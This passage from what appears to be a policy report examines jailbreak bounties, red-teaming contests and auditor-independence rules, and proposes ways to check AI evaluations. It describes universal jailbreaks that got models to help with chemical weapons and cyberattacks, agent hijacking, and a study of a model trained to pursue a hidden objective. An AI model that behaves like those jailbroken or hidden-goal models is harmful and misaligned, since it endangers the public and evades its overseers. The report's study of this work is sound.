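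| Gray Swan and UK AI Security Institute, March–April 2025 | $171,800 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million attempts | More than 62,000 |
| Gray Swan's follow-up, late 2025 | $40,000 | 464 | About 272,000 attempts | 8,648 |

The spring contest cost less than $3 in prizes per success, whereas Code4rena's early contests offered about $14,500 per high-severity bug. These prices aren't directly comparable, because Gray Swan's participants could break a model many times in much the same way and have each success counted.

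The follow-up had about a seventh as many attempts and successes as the spring contest. The success rate was 3.4% in the spring contest and 3.2% in the follow-up, but this similarity means little because the models, tasks and rules were different.

Gray Swan has since repeated the follow-up contest several times. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes the company's largest competition, which began in October 2026 with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), participants attacked agents together with the software that companies ship around them, which makes the test more realistic. A person had to supervise each agent, and Gray Swan barred anyone who ignored a misbehaving agent.

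OpenAI has run several bounties for universal jailbreaks that get a model to help with biological weapons. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty* offered $25,000 for one prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten questions. In July 2026, OpenAI turned the series into a permanent private programme and raised the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Participants must sign a confidentiality agreement, so they can't tell outsiders what they found.

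OpenAI also has a public bounty for other safety problems, which pays up to $7,500, according to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. The company now pays up to nearly $172,000 for conventional security flaws, according to Ticong's *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (2026). If skilled hackers respond to the size of rewards as Google's did, this gap will draw them from safety problems to security flaws.

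In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty and asks people to report them through its products. When the two tried this, they could rate an answer as unsafe but had no way to describe the method that produced it.

### Attacks that work only some of the time

An attack on a smart contract gives the same result each time, but an attack on an AI model may work once and fail the next time. OpenAI (2026) therefore pays people for hijacking an agent only if the attack works at least half the time.

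Checking this takes many runs. If an attack works in five tries out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 19% to 81%. The rule also excludes some attacks that could do real harm. An attack that works a tenth of the time has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten tries, and a criminal can try it in thousands of emails.

Dziemian and colleagues reran some of the successful attacks on the same models, and many failed. Even on the Claude and GPT models, which were among the hardest to break, only somewhere above half of the attacks worked again.

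### When are two jailbreaks the same?

Judges can often trace duplicate smart-contract bugs to the same line of code, but they can't trace a model's failures this way. Dziemian and colleagues removed an attack as a duplicate only if somebody had already used exactly the same text on the same model and task, so a successful attack with one word changed counted as new.

They later found 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one participant. Together these worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. A judge looking for root causes might count them as one flaw, but nine models might need nine separate fixes, so counting nine could also make sense.

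Contest organisers can avoid rewarding many variations of the same finding by limiting how many findings each entrant can submit. In OpenAI's *Red‑Teaming Challenge* for one of its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each team could report at most five distinct issues.

### Who decides what counts as serious?

Judges can often rate the severity of a smart-contract bug by how much money an attacker could steal, but the harm from a jailbreak depends on what somebody does with the answer. Developers also disagree on when a jailbreak is universal. Anthropic required answers to ten questions in its bounty and eight in its demonstration. OpenAI reduced its requirement from ten questions to five for GPT-5.5 (*GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models, requires success on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

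The number of questions and the share required for success greatly affect how often a method succeeds. If a method has an 80% chance of working on each question, independently of the others, it would work on all of ten questions in 11% of tries, all of five in 33%, and more than three-quarters of ten in 68%.

In its demonstration, Anthropic judged one of the four complete successes universal and another borderline. Its automatic grader also made mistakes, refusing to grade about 1% of submissions. Anthropic was grading attacks on its own product, although it paid all four participants and explained its decisions.

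Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers often grade jailbreaks by unpublished criteria and have a reason to understate severity, because a serious jailbreak damages their reputation. Gray Swan reduced this conflict of interest in its spring contest by having government experts hear appeals. Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to write and publish a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Outsiders can use a published scale to dispute a grade, even if the developer still assigns it.

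### Fixes, side effects and new versions

A programmer can often repair a smart contract by changing a few lines. It is harder to make a model refuse dangerous requests but not harmless ones. If the medicine chatbot's developer blocked every question about overdoses, a nurse treating an overdose could not get help from it.

Anthropic's prototype survived the bounty, but it refused too many harmless questions and used a lot of computing power. Anthropic then built a version whose filters raised the share of attacks blocked from 14% to over 95% in a test of 10,000 machine-written attacks. The filters increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and computing use by 23.7%. The prototype's clean bounty result therefore applied to a system that Anthropic went on to change. Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks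 of an updated system, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

If a contest counts only successful attacks, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. The organisers of the spring 2025 contest also asked people to look for harmless requests that models refused. A developer's score should combine successful attacks and these mistaken refusals.

There is less evidence of what developers changed after Gray Swan's contests. Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the attacks on its own models. When the researchers reran their selection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Google may have made this improvement without using anything from the contest.

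Developers also replace their models often, so a contest result goes out of date quickly. A result may not cover every product that uses the model. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty applied only to the model inside one desktop program.

Open-weight models have the opposite problem, because old versions can stay in use indefinitely. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reports that a publicly known attack still worked, unmodified, on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The developer could fix its next release but not the copies already downloaded.

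### Which harms suit payment per finding?

Paying per finding works best when an outsider can demonstrate the harm, a judge can check it and the developer can fix it. For example, a program can check whether an agent sent a user's files to an attacker, and one conversation can prove that a medicine chatbot sometimes recommends an overdose.

A prize for finding one failure can't confirm a claim about how often a model behaves a certain way. Confirming that a chatbot refers 99% of suicidal users to a pharmacist, for example, requires a random sample of conversations.

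Attacking a model also won't reveal most organisational failures, such as a sales manager overruling the safety team. Finding those takes an auditor with access to records and staff.

Contests and bounties are also poorly suited to measuring dangerous capabilities. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it may be dangerous to publish the conversation that proves it, and only a few experts can judge whether the instructions would work. Developers can limit the danger by setting fixed questions, vetting participants and keeping the results secret. A contest or bounty run this way may help them improve their safeguards, but it gives outsiders little assurance.

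A bounty for jailbreaks also tests a model's safeguards more than its abilities. Even if nobody gets past the filters, the model may still have dangerous knowledge that someone who stole the model could use. Kahn reports that Gray Swan runs private contests for developers, sometimes on models without safeguards, and that the participants are vetted and sign confidentiality agreements.

### Measuring how hard people tried

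NIST, the American standards agency, calls contests "a unique way to assess how secure today's AI systems are". In the two Gray Swan contests, participants broke every model they attacked. Davies says in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK AI Security Institute's testers have also broken every frontier model they have examined, though doing so now takes much more effort. Since all these models were broken, the effort needed to break a model is more informative than whether it can be broken.

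The number of successful attacks in a contest mostly reflects how many attempts people made. In the follow-up contest, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ways to break the models. A larger prize could therefore make the same model look worse by attracting more attempts.

A success rate accounts for the number of attempts, but organisers have to choose whether to count every attempt or only those that participants submit for judging. In the follow-up, one in 31 of all attempts succeeded, compared with one in eight of those submitted. Counting all attempts, the success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

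That difference probably reflects the models more than the attackers. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names, most models were attacked by 130 to 160 people, and the ranking stayed fairly stable throughout. But they warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real use. Participants could choose where to focus their effort, and they saw more of the agent's conversation than a real attacker normally would.

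FAR.AI avoided differences in human effort by running the same automated attacks on four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would have to spend $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and under $300 to find one for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

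These costs are for an unskilled attacker using one set of known methods. FAR.AI says an expert could find many more jailbreaks in some models. A few days later, Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper wrote that someone had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The leaderboard can expose weak models, but a high price on it does not show that a model can resist a skilled attacker.

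Time to first success is easy to understand, but a single success gives only a very rough estimate of how often attacks succeed. Suppose people attack a model at a steady pace and first break it after 1,000 hours. If successes come at random, the 95% confidence interval for the average time between them runs from about 270 to 39,500 hours.

The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's two tests. The demonstration produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, a 3,000-hour test would find none 44% of the time, so the prototype's test could have found none by luck. Calendar days are an even less reliable measure. It took five days for anyone to pass every question, but Anthropic announced the cash prizes only on the third day, which may have changed how hard people tried.

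Organisers can also rerun a contest's attacks on later models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* does this for new releases and estimates the chance that a single attempt will succeed. For attacks seeking help with chemical weapons, the estimate in November 2026 was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 50 tries for an even chance of success against Astra and about 12 against Neon. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one version of an attack may also resist others.

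Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. Developers sponsor its contests and hire it to test their models, which gives it a reason not to offend them. Publishing the same measurements for many competing companies makes favouritism somewhat easier to notice.

To check a fix, organisers could show the developer half of the successful attacks and keep the rest secret. If, after the fix, the attacks the developer saw work 5% of the time instead of 60%, but the secret ones still work 40% of the time, the developer has mostly learned to block the examples it saw. New attackers should also try the repaired model, because rerunning old attacks doesn't test whether people can find a way around the fix.

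Finding those attackers is becoming harder. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people now have both the skill and the willingness to attack frontier models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical knowledge than fooling a chatbot did. If a contest attracts weaker participants each year, models could appear to improve when they have not.

### Legal protection and places to report flaws

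People who test models outside an official programme may break the developer's terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asked developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed standard reports for AI flaws, programmes that accept more kinds of flaw, and a central system for passing reports to every affected developer.

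Developers have adopted only parts of this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that by August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Researchers still couldn't be sure that legal protections covered them, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. Barton-Cooper had sent SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, evidence of a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

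OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for biological and chemical risks restrict what participants can say, even about flaws the companies have fixed. It is unclear whether a participant may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Secrecy makes sense while a dangerous jailbreak still works, but a permanent ban on disclosure stops outsiders from learning how often people break the safeguards and how long repairs take.

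Anthropic has a more open programme for reporting jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It set this up after the US government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5, within days of its launch, over such a jailbreak. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also tell other affected developers, and can publish the finding once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing, so it may attract few people who hunt for flaws for a living.

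In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws to CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since 1988. Developers can still choose whether to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to grade reports, pay finders from a fund that developers contribute to, and publish the number and severity of each model's jailbreaks and how long the developer took to fix them.

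## Which rules on hiring, paying and checking auditors have kept audits honest?

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from factories in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed the rules for some of the state's pollution auditors and sent other people to repeat the auditors' measurements. They could then compare the auditors' reports with the factories' actual chimney emissions, a kind of check that researchers who study accountants can rarely make.

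### What auditors reported under the old system

Gujarat introduced India's first third-party environmental audits in 1996. Each factory chose and paid an auditor to measure its air and water pollution. The state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, needed accurate readings to know which factories were breaking the law. By 2009 the board had reason to distrust the auditors' readings and asked the four economists for help, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL, a research network to which the economists belong, runs field trials of public policies.

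Auditors working under this system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did, so the auditors missed at least 52 of every 59 offending plants. Across all pollutants, 29% of audits under this system wrongly reported emissions below the legal limit, according to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013).

Duflo and colleagues found that auditors systematically reported readings just below the limit. Careless measurement is unlikely to explain this, because a faulty instrument should read too high about as often as too low.

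Some auditors were much better than others. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), a companion paper, found that plants with accurate auditors received fewer costly penalties from the regulator. These auditors also seemed to earn more, though the estimates were imprecise. A good reputation therefore had some value in the old market, but not enough to make honest audits common.

### New rules for half of the plants

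The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. About half kept the old system. The others got a randomly assigned auditor, so they could not choose a lenient one or dismiss a strict one. Their auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant. Technical staff from engineering colleges returned to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings, a process called back-checking. In the second year, auditors could earn a bonus for accuracy.

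Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to submit a false reading, according to J-PAL. If false passes fell by the same proportion from the earlier 29%, they would occur in about 6% of audits. The plants also cut their emissions by 28%, mainly because the worst polluters improved. The regulator used the reports to enforce the law, so a plant that could no longer count on a false reading had a reason to pollute less.

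Increasing inspections alone achieved much less. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes a related experiment in which the four economists doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. Inspectors who chose where to go using their own judgement found more of the extreme polluters. Random assignment is useful for matching auditors with clients because it stops them from picking each other, but choosing inspection sites at random wastes an experienced inspector's knowledge of where to look.

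### Which of the changes mattered?

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so they could measure only the combined effect. Testing every combination of the three would have meant dividing the plants into eight groups of about 59. The bonus came later, but its effect is also hard to isolate because auditors by then had a year's experience of the new system and knew that the back-checks were real.

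Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they were more truthful under the new one. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more skilful or more honest people.

Each change probably made the others more effective. An auditor who earns a fixed fee and isn't chosen by the plant has no reason to lie for it, but could still save a day's work by making up a reading. Back-checks discourage that. If checkers repeat a fifth of all readings at random, an auditor who invents one reading has an 80% chance of escaping notice, but one who invents ten has only an 11% chance. Back-checks might do less if plants still chose their auditors, because an auditor would weigh the risk of being caught against the near-certain loss of a client for reporting honestly.

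### After the experiment

Gujarat adopted much of the new system in 2015. From March that year, the regulator's software assigned auditors automatically, so neither auditors nor officials could influence the choice. Factories making certain products had to pay a fixed price for their audits. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the guidelines required a second check of auditors' work. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* also reports that the regulator began assigning auditors at random and setting their fees in advance.

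Both organisations were involved in the research, and their accounts describe the rules Gujarat adopted but not how accurate its audits were afterwards. Checking whether auditors remained truthful would require another round of independent measurements, and nobody appears to have published one.

India adopted only part of this design in its national rules of August 2025. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) requires random assignment and bars auditors from having a financial interest in a project or auditing their own earlier work, but leaves fees to later guidelines. The rules also allow audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company behind a project, and do not explain how this fits with random assignment.

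A new agency will monitor auditors' performance, but the rules don't specifically require it to repeat their measurements. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. That safeguard depends on having officials available to inspect sites, but Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at state pollution boards were vacant.

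### Assigning evaluators to AI developers

Random assignment works best when many auditors can do the same job, which is not yet true of AI evaluators. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) suggests appointing auditors from a pool according to their expertise. A public body could exclude anyone with a conflict of interest, then draw at random within each speciality. If only one qualified evaluator remained, the public body could still appoint them, and the developer could not threaten to hire someone else.

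Frequent draws would waste what evaluators learn about a company. In the earlier audit-pricing example, changing auditors costs 35 for start-up and switching, compared with 100 for a year's audit. With three eligible evaluators and a new draw every year, the auditor would change in two years out of three on average, which would cost about 23 a year. Holding the draw every three years would reduce that to about 8 a year.

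Developers would also have to trust every evaluator in the pool with their secrets. A developer could reasonably object to an evaluator with poor computer security, for example. But if it could reject evaluators without giving a reason, it could keep rejecting them until it got the one it wanted. Vetting the whole pool before the draw would make this harder.

Central payment would be easier to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund, which would hire the evaluators. This would also meet one of Brundage and colleagues' conditions for an AAL-3 audit, that the audited company not pay the auditor. A fixed fee suits factories, where audits are much alike, but an evaluator paid the same for a simple chatbot as for an agent able to run experiments would have a reason to skimp on the agent. The fund could instead agree on the scope first and pay for the time needed.

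Neither rule would help much if developers still controlled access. In Gujarat, the regulator could penalise a factory. An AI evaluator would need backing from a similar authority that could require a developer to provide the model and the records.

### When investors pay for ratings

Another way to stop companies from paying for their own assessments is to charge the people who use them. Credit rating agencies once charged investors, but Moody's switched to charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated the same bonds while Moody's was paid by issuers and S&P was still paid by investors.

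*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower while investors paid S&P, but rose to match Moody's once issuers paid both agencies. S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, on bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality.

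This pattern suggests that S&P was trying to please issuers, but a higher rating may also be a more accurate one. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same period and found that agencies that charged issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, compared with agencies that charged investors. One possible reason is that companies share more private information with agencies they hire, so charging issuers may improve an agency's information even as it tempts the agency to flatter them.

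Credit rating agencies that investors pay can be biased too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research that found paying clients' investment positions biased ratings. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating.

Hospitals, insurers and other large customers could pay for AI audits in the same way. They would want to know about flaws that might harm them, but might not pay to investigate dangers to other people. They would also be reluctant to fund a report that their competitors could read for free, and if they kept it private, the public would not learn what the auditor found. The developer might also show less to an auditor it had not hired, which matters more in an audit of an unreleased AI model than in an audit of a company that already publishes accounts.

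### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB, the American accounting board that inspected BF Borgers, also has authority over foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States, but some governments have refused to let its inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings.

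Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox report in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017) that when inspectors found more deficiencies in a firm's audits of financial controls, the firm went on to give more clients adverse opinions. These included more of the clients whose accounts were misstated, so the auditors were not just becoming harsher with everyone. Their fees also rose, which is consistent with their doing more work.

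These studies were not randomized, so they are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. They also describe average effects, and individual firms can differ. BF Borgers, for example, kept gaining clients after a bad inspection. Criticism has little effect on an auditor whose clients don't mind it, unless a regulator can bar the firm from auditing.

Inspection could suit AI evaluation because a small team could examine every evaluator each year instead of a sample. Inspectors could read test logs, see how much time staff spent on each risk and check whether the final report omitted bad results. They would need a legal right to see records that evaluators now hold under confidentiality agreements.

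Specialists are scarce, so an inspector might have recently worked for the evaluator under inspection, or hope to work there next. Inspectors would also struggle to judge whether a test was good enough, because the field has no agreed standard. They might concentrate on missing paperwork, which is easier to prove, and encourage evaluators to concentrate on paperwork too.

### Changing the auditor or the team

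The European Union generally requires large listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, though member states can allow extensions. A firm near the end of its term has little future income from the client to lose, so it should find it easier to resist the client's pressure. The United States lets companies keep the same firm but requires the partner in charge to change after five years.

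Evidence from Italy, which has required rotation for decades, partly supports this. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016) found that auditors became more conservative in the last three years before a compulsory change. But *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that audit quality was lower in the first years after a change. Outgoing auditors charged about 7% more than usual in their final year. Their replacements initially charged about 16% less than normal, then later charged more than normal. Rotation therefore created more of the first-year discounts that worry regulators.

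Factory audits offer evidence on changing individual auditors rather than audit firms. Many Western brands send auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the factory before, and when the factory paid for the audit. Less trained, less experienced and all-male teams also reported fewer violations.

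Short and colleagues could count only the violations that auditors reported, because nobody went back to find the true number. Some returning auditors may have found fewer problems because the factory had fixed them. Even so, the results suggest that familiarity can make auditors less critical and that training can help them notice more.

Rotating AI evaluation firms would be difficult if only one or two worked in a speciality. Rotating the people within a firm would preserve more knowledge, but an organisation with 20 staff may have only a few people who can do a particular test. A compromise would be to replace part of the team each year. Because models change quickly, not knowing last year's system would hinder a newcomer less than not knowing how the audited company keeps records and makes decisions.

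### When governments do the audit themselves

Governments sometimes keep the most important audits for their own staff. Stein and colleagues compared nine audit regimes, almost all American, and divided each audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For devices that emit radio signals, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies oversee them.

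Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where failures could seriously harm outsiders, risks were uncertain, claims were expensive to verify and auditors needed sensitive information. They also did more in industries with only a few large companies. In industries with many companies, such as radio equipment, the government would struggle to test every product itself.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests of critical risks that require access to a model's inner workings, because frontier AI has few developers and a lot of sensitive information. They would leave standard tests that need only ordinary access to a model, and most audits of company governance and security, to private firms under public oversight. They estimate that a public body in a country like the United States would need hundreds of audit staff, since investigating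 a single threat could take up to a dozen people.

Their comparison shows how governments divide the work but does not measure which arrangement catches the most problems. Aviation shows that official responsibility does not guarantee independence. The American aviation regulator lets manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf. Boeing employees did so for the 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

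Government auditors would not depend on developers' fees, but they could face pressure from ministers who want a national AI company to succeed. They would also compete with that company for staff. If they lacked expertise, they might rely on the developer to explain its own evidence.

### How to back-check an AI evaluation

In Gujarat, a checker could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. An AI evaluation has no single reading to repeat. But if the model is stored, a checker can run exactly the same version months later, which is impossible with a chimney's past emissions.

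The developer would first have to preserve the model together with its filters, instructions and connected tools. The evaluator would keep its tasks, scoring program and full transcripts. Both could record a cryptographic hash of their files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. After the evaluator submitted its report, an independent body would choose at random which parts to repeat, so that neither side could know in advance where to take extra care.

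| Part of the evaluation | How a second party could check it | What the check could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Results of fixed tests | Run a random sample of the tasks again on the stored version | Tests that are too easy; a model that recognises the test both times |
| Grading of answers | Ask other experts to grade a sample of transcripts without seeing the first grades | Mistakes that both groups of experts make |
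| Red-teaming | Give a new team the same access and time, and compare the findings | Attacks that neither team thinks of |
| Claims about company practices | Draw a new sample of records and interview different staff | Records that the developer hides from both parties |

Models do not always give the same answer, so the checker should expect small differences. Suppose an evaluator reports 20 failures in 1,000 tasks, or 2%. If a checker repeats 50 tasks and finds three failures, the rate is 6%, but that is weak evidence against the evaluator, because a true failure rate of 2% would produce three or more failures about 8% of the time. Finding 25 failures in 500 tasks would be much harder to explain by chance.

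In red-teaming, the overlap between two teams' findings can help estimate what both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 kinds of flaw, the other finds 10, and six are the same. If all flaws were equally easy to find and the teams worked independently, there would be about 12 × 10/6, or 20, kinds in total. The teams together found 16, so about four would remain. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones, so the true number is probably higher. The estimate also depends on how the checker decides whether two flaws are the same kind.

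A more direct test is to give evaluators a model with a known problem. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. Such exercises can show whether an evaluator has the necessary skills and access, but a planted problem may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

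The checker would need to be chosen carefully because the field is so small. A rival evaluator could gain by exaggerating mistakes, or it could go easy on a firm that might check the rival's work next year. A government institute would have less commercial interest in the result, and some institutes already handle confidential models. The institute would still need a right of access that the developer could not withdraw after a critical report.

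There are so few frontier developers that back-checking one whole audit in five might mean checking only one a year. Repeating a small part of every audit would give each evaluator a reason to be careful every time. The developer might replace the model before a back-check was finished, but the result would still help readers judge the evaluator's next report, because a back-check measures the evaluator's accuracy as well as the system's safety.

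## Can liability or insurance make auditors pay for being wrong?

Back-checks can show that an auditor was wrong, but they deter only an auditor with something to lose. As in the model of credit ratings, an evaluator tempted to pass an unsafe system weighs the value of keeping the client, *V*, against the chance of exposure, *q*, times what exposure would cost it, *L*. Honesty pays only if

*qL* > *V*

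If the client will bring in $2 million of future fees and the chance of exposure is 5%, the auditor's loss if exposed has to exceed $40 million for the expected loss to outweigh the fees. If the chance were 50%, a loss of just over $4 million would be enough.

Apart from any licence, an auditor can lose future business or capital it has staked on its conclusions, or have to pay damages in court. Most AI evaluators do not have $40 million to lose. An evaluator whose assets and future profits total $5 million can lose no more than that, whatever a court says it owes, so the threat of loss deters it only if the chance of exposure is above 40%.

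### Losing clients

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after its client Enron, an energy company, admitted that it had overstated its profits. Enron had paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, but the firm's worldwide revenue was about $9 billion, so Andersen lost far more than Enron was worth to it. The risk of such a loss did not make Andersen audit Enron honestly. One reason may be that the partner in charge of the audit stood to lose his main client, while thousands of colleagues shared the risk to the firm.

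Andersen's fall is hard to attribute to lost reputation alone. Prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice after staff shredded documents, investors sued, and its conviction meant it could no longer audit public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm was left.

Japan offers a better test, because auditors there faced almost no threat of lawsuits. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012), in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, studied ChuoAoyama, PwC's Japanese affiliate, which had approved the accounts of Kanebo, a cosmetics company whose managers were committing a massive fraud. The regulator suspended ChuoAoyama for two months in 2006, and about a quarter of its clients left. Some may have left because they needed an auditor who was allowed to work. But Murase, Numata and Takeda, in *Reputation of Low-Quality Big 4 and Non-Big 4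 Auditors*, found that former clients more concerned about their own reputations tended to move away from the firm's successor, Misuzu, which later collapsed.

Suppose a quarter of an auditor's clients would leave if a false pass came to light, and all its clients are equally valuable. At a 5% chance of exposure, the auditor would need more than 80 clients before its expected loss exceeded the value of keeping one client with a false pass. An evaluator with five AI developers as clients would have far too little to lose, even if all five left. Its clients might also stay, as many of BF Borgers's did after its bad inspections. A non-profit evaluator may have more to fear from its donors and staff, who could leave if they stopped trusting its work.

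### Paying damages

Lawsuits can cost an auditor money even when its clients don't care about the quality of its audits. The injured person must have a right to sue, and usually has to prove that the auditor was careless and that this caused the harm. New York's highest court ruled in 1931 that ordinary negligence did not make accountants liable to everyone who relied on their report, because the number of possible claimants had no limit. A patient harmed by a medical chatbot could face a similar obstacle in suing an evaluator hired by the developer.

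Some evidence suggests that auditors become less cautious when they face less legal liability. In 1995 the United States made it harder for investors to sue and generally limited the damages a careless auditor owed to its own share of the blame. Marshall Geiger and Kannan Raghunandan found in 2001 that, after the change, auditors warned in advance about fewer of the companies that went bankrupt. Other things changed in those years too, so the law may not explain the whole difference.

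Clive Lennox and Bing Li (2012) found no decline in audit quality or fees when accounting firms became limited liability partnerships, which protect partners' personal savings from claims over their colleagues' work. But the firms could still lose everything, so this result does not show that capping a firm's own liability would be harmless.

Germany caps what the auditor of a listed company owes for an ordinary careless mistake at €16 million, up from €4 million before the payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020. A 5% chance of paying €16 million is an expected loss of €800,000, which would outweigh a client worth less than that. The cap doesn't protect an auditor who lies, but claimants may struggle to prove intent.

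Supporters of liability caps argue that one enormous claim could destroy a large audit firm and that auditors cannot buy enough insurance against it. Large firms often insure themselves through affiliates they own, which has the advantage that the people who can prevent bad work also pay for it. If an outside insurer pays the damages, the auditor loses only the uninsured part and any increase in later premiums.

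Unlimited liability could also make AI audits less useful. An evaluator with 20 staff might turn away the riskiest developers, or make only claims that could never be proved false, such as "we found no serious problem in the tests we ran". Evaluators are already scarce, so modest liability for claims they can check, such as whether the model they tested is the one on sale, would probably do more good than ruinous liability for failing to predict a catastrophe.

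### Sherlock's promise to pay for missed bugs

Sherlock, a smart-contract platform, offered to pay when its audits missed a bug. Euler, a cryptocurrency lending platform, announced that Sherlock audited and insured it from the day it launched.

The money for claims came from people who deposited cryptocurrency in a shared pool. According to DL News, depositors earned about 19% a year, while projects paid Sherlock 3% of the amount covered, or $60,000 a year for $2 million of cover. To fund that return from premiums alone, Sherlock would have needed to sell more than six times as much cover as it held in deposits and have no claims that year. Sherlock also lent out some of the pool, and depositors lost $4 million when a trading firm defaulted.

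In March 2023 an attacker took about $197 million from Euler. The auditor Sherlock covered Euler for up to $7 million, but the policy also limited claims relative to the size of the pool, which reduced the claim to $4.5 million, according to The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance*. That was about 2% of the stolen money, but equal to 21 years of premiums on $7 million of cover. A second insurer, Nexus Mutual, bore $1 million of the cost through Sherlock's own policy, according to its *Euler Finance Exploit*. Euler's users were rescued only when the attacker returned assets, which were worth about $240 million, according to Euler Labs, because cryptocurrency prices had risen.

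The claim and another hack strained Sherlock's finances, though its contest rules still list cover as an optional extra. Most of the loss fell on depositors, who may have known little about code, rather than on the reviewers who missed the bug. Reviewers would be under more direct pressure to find bugs if they had to put some of their own pay into the pool.

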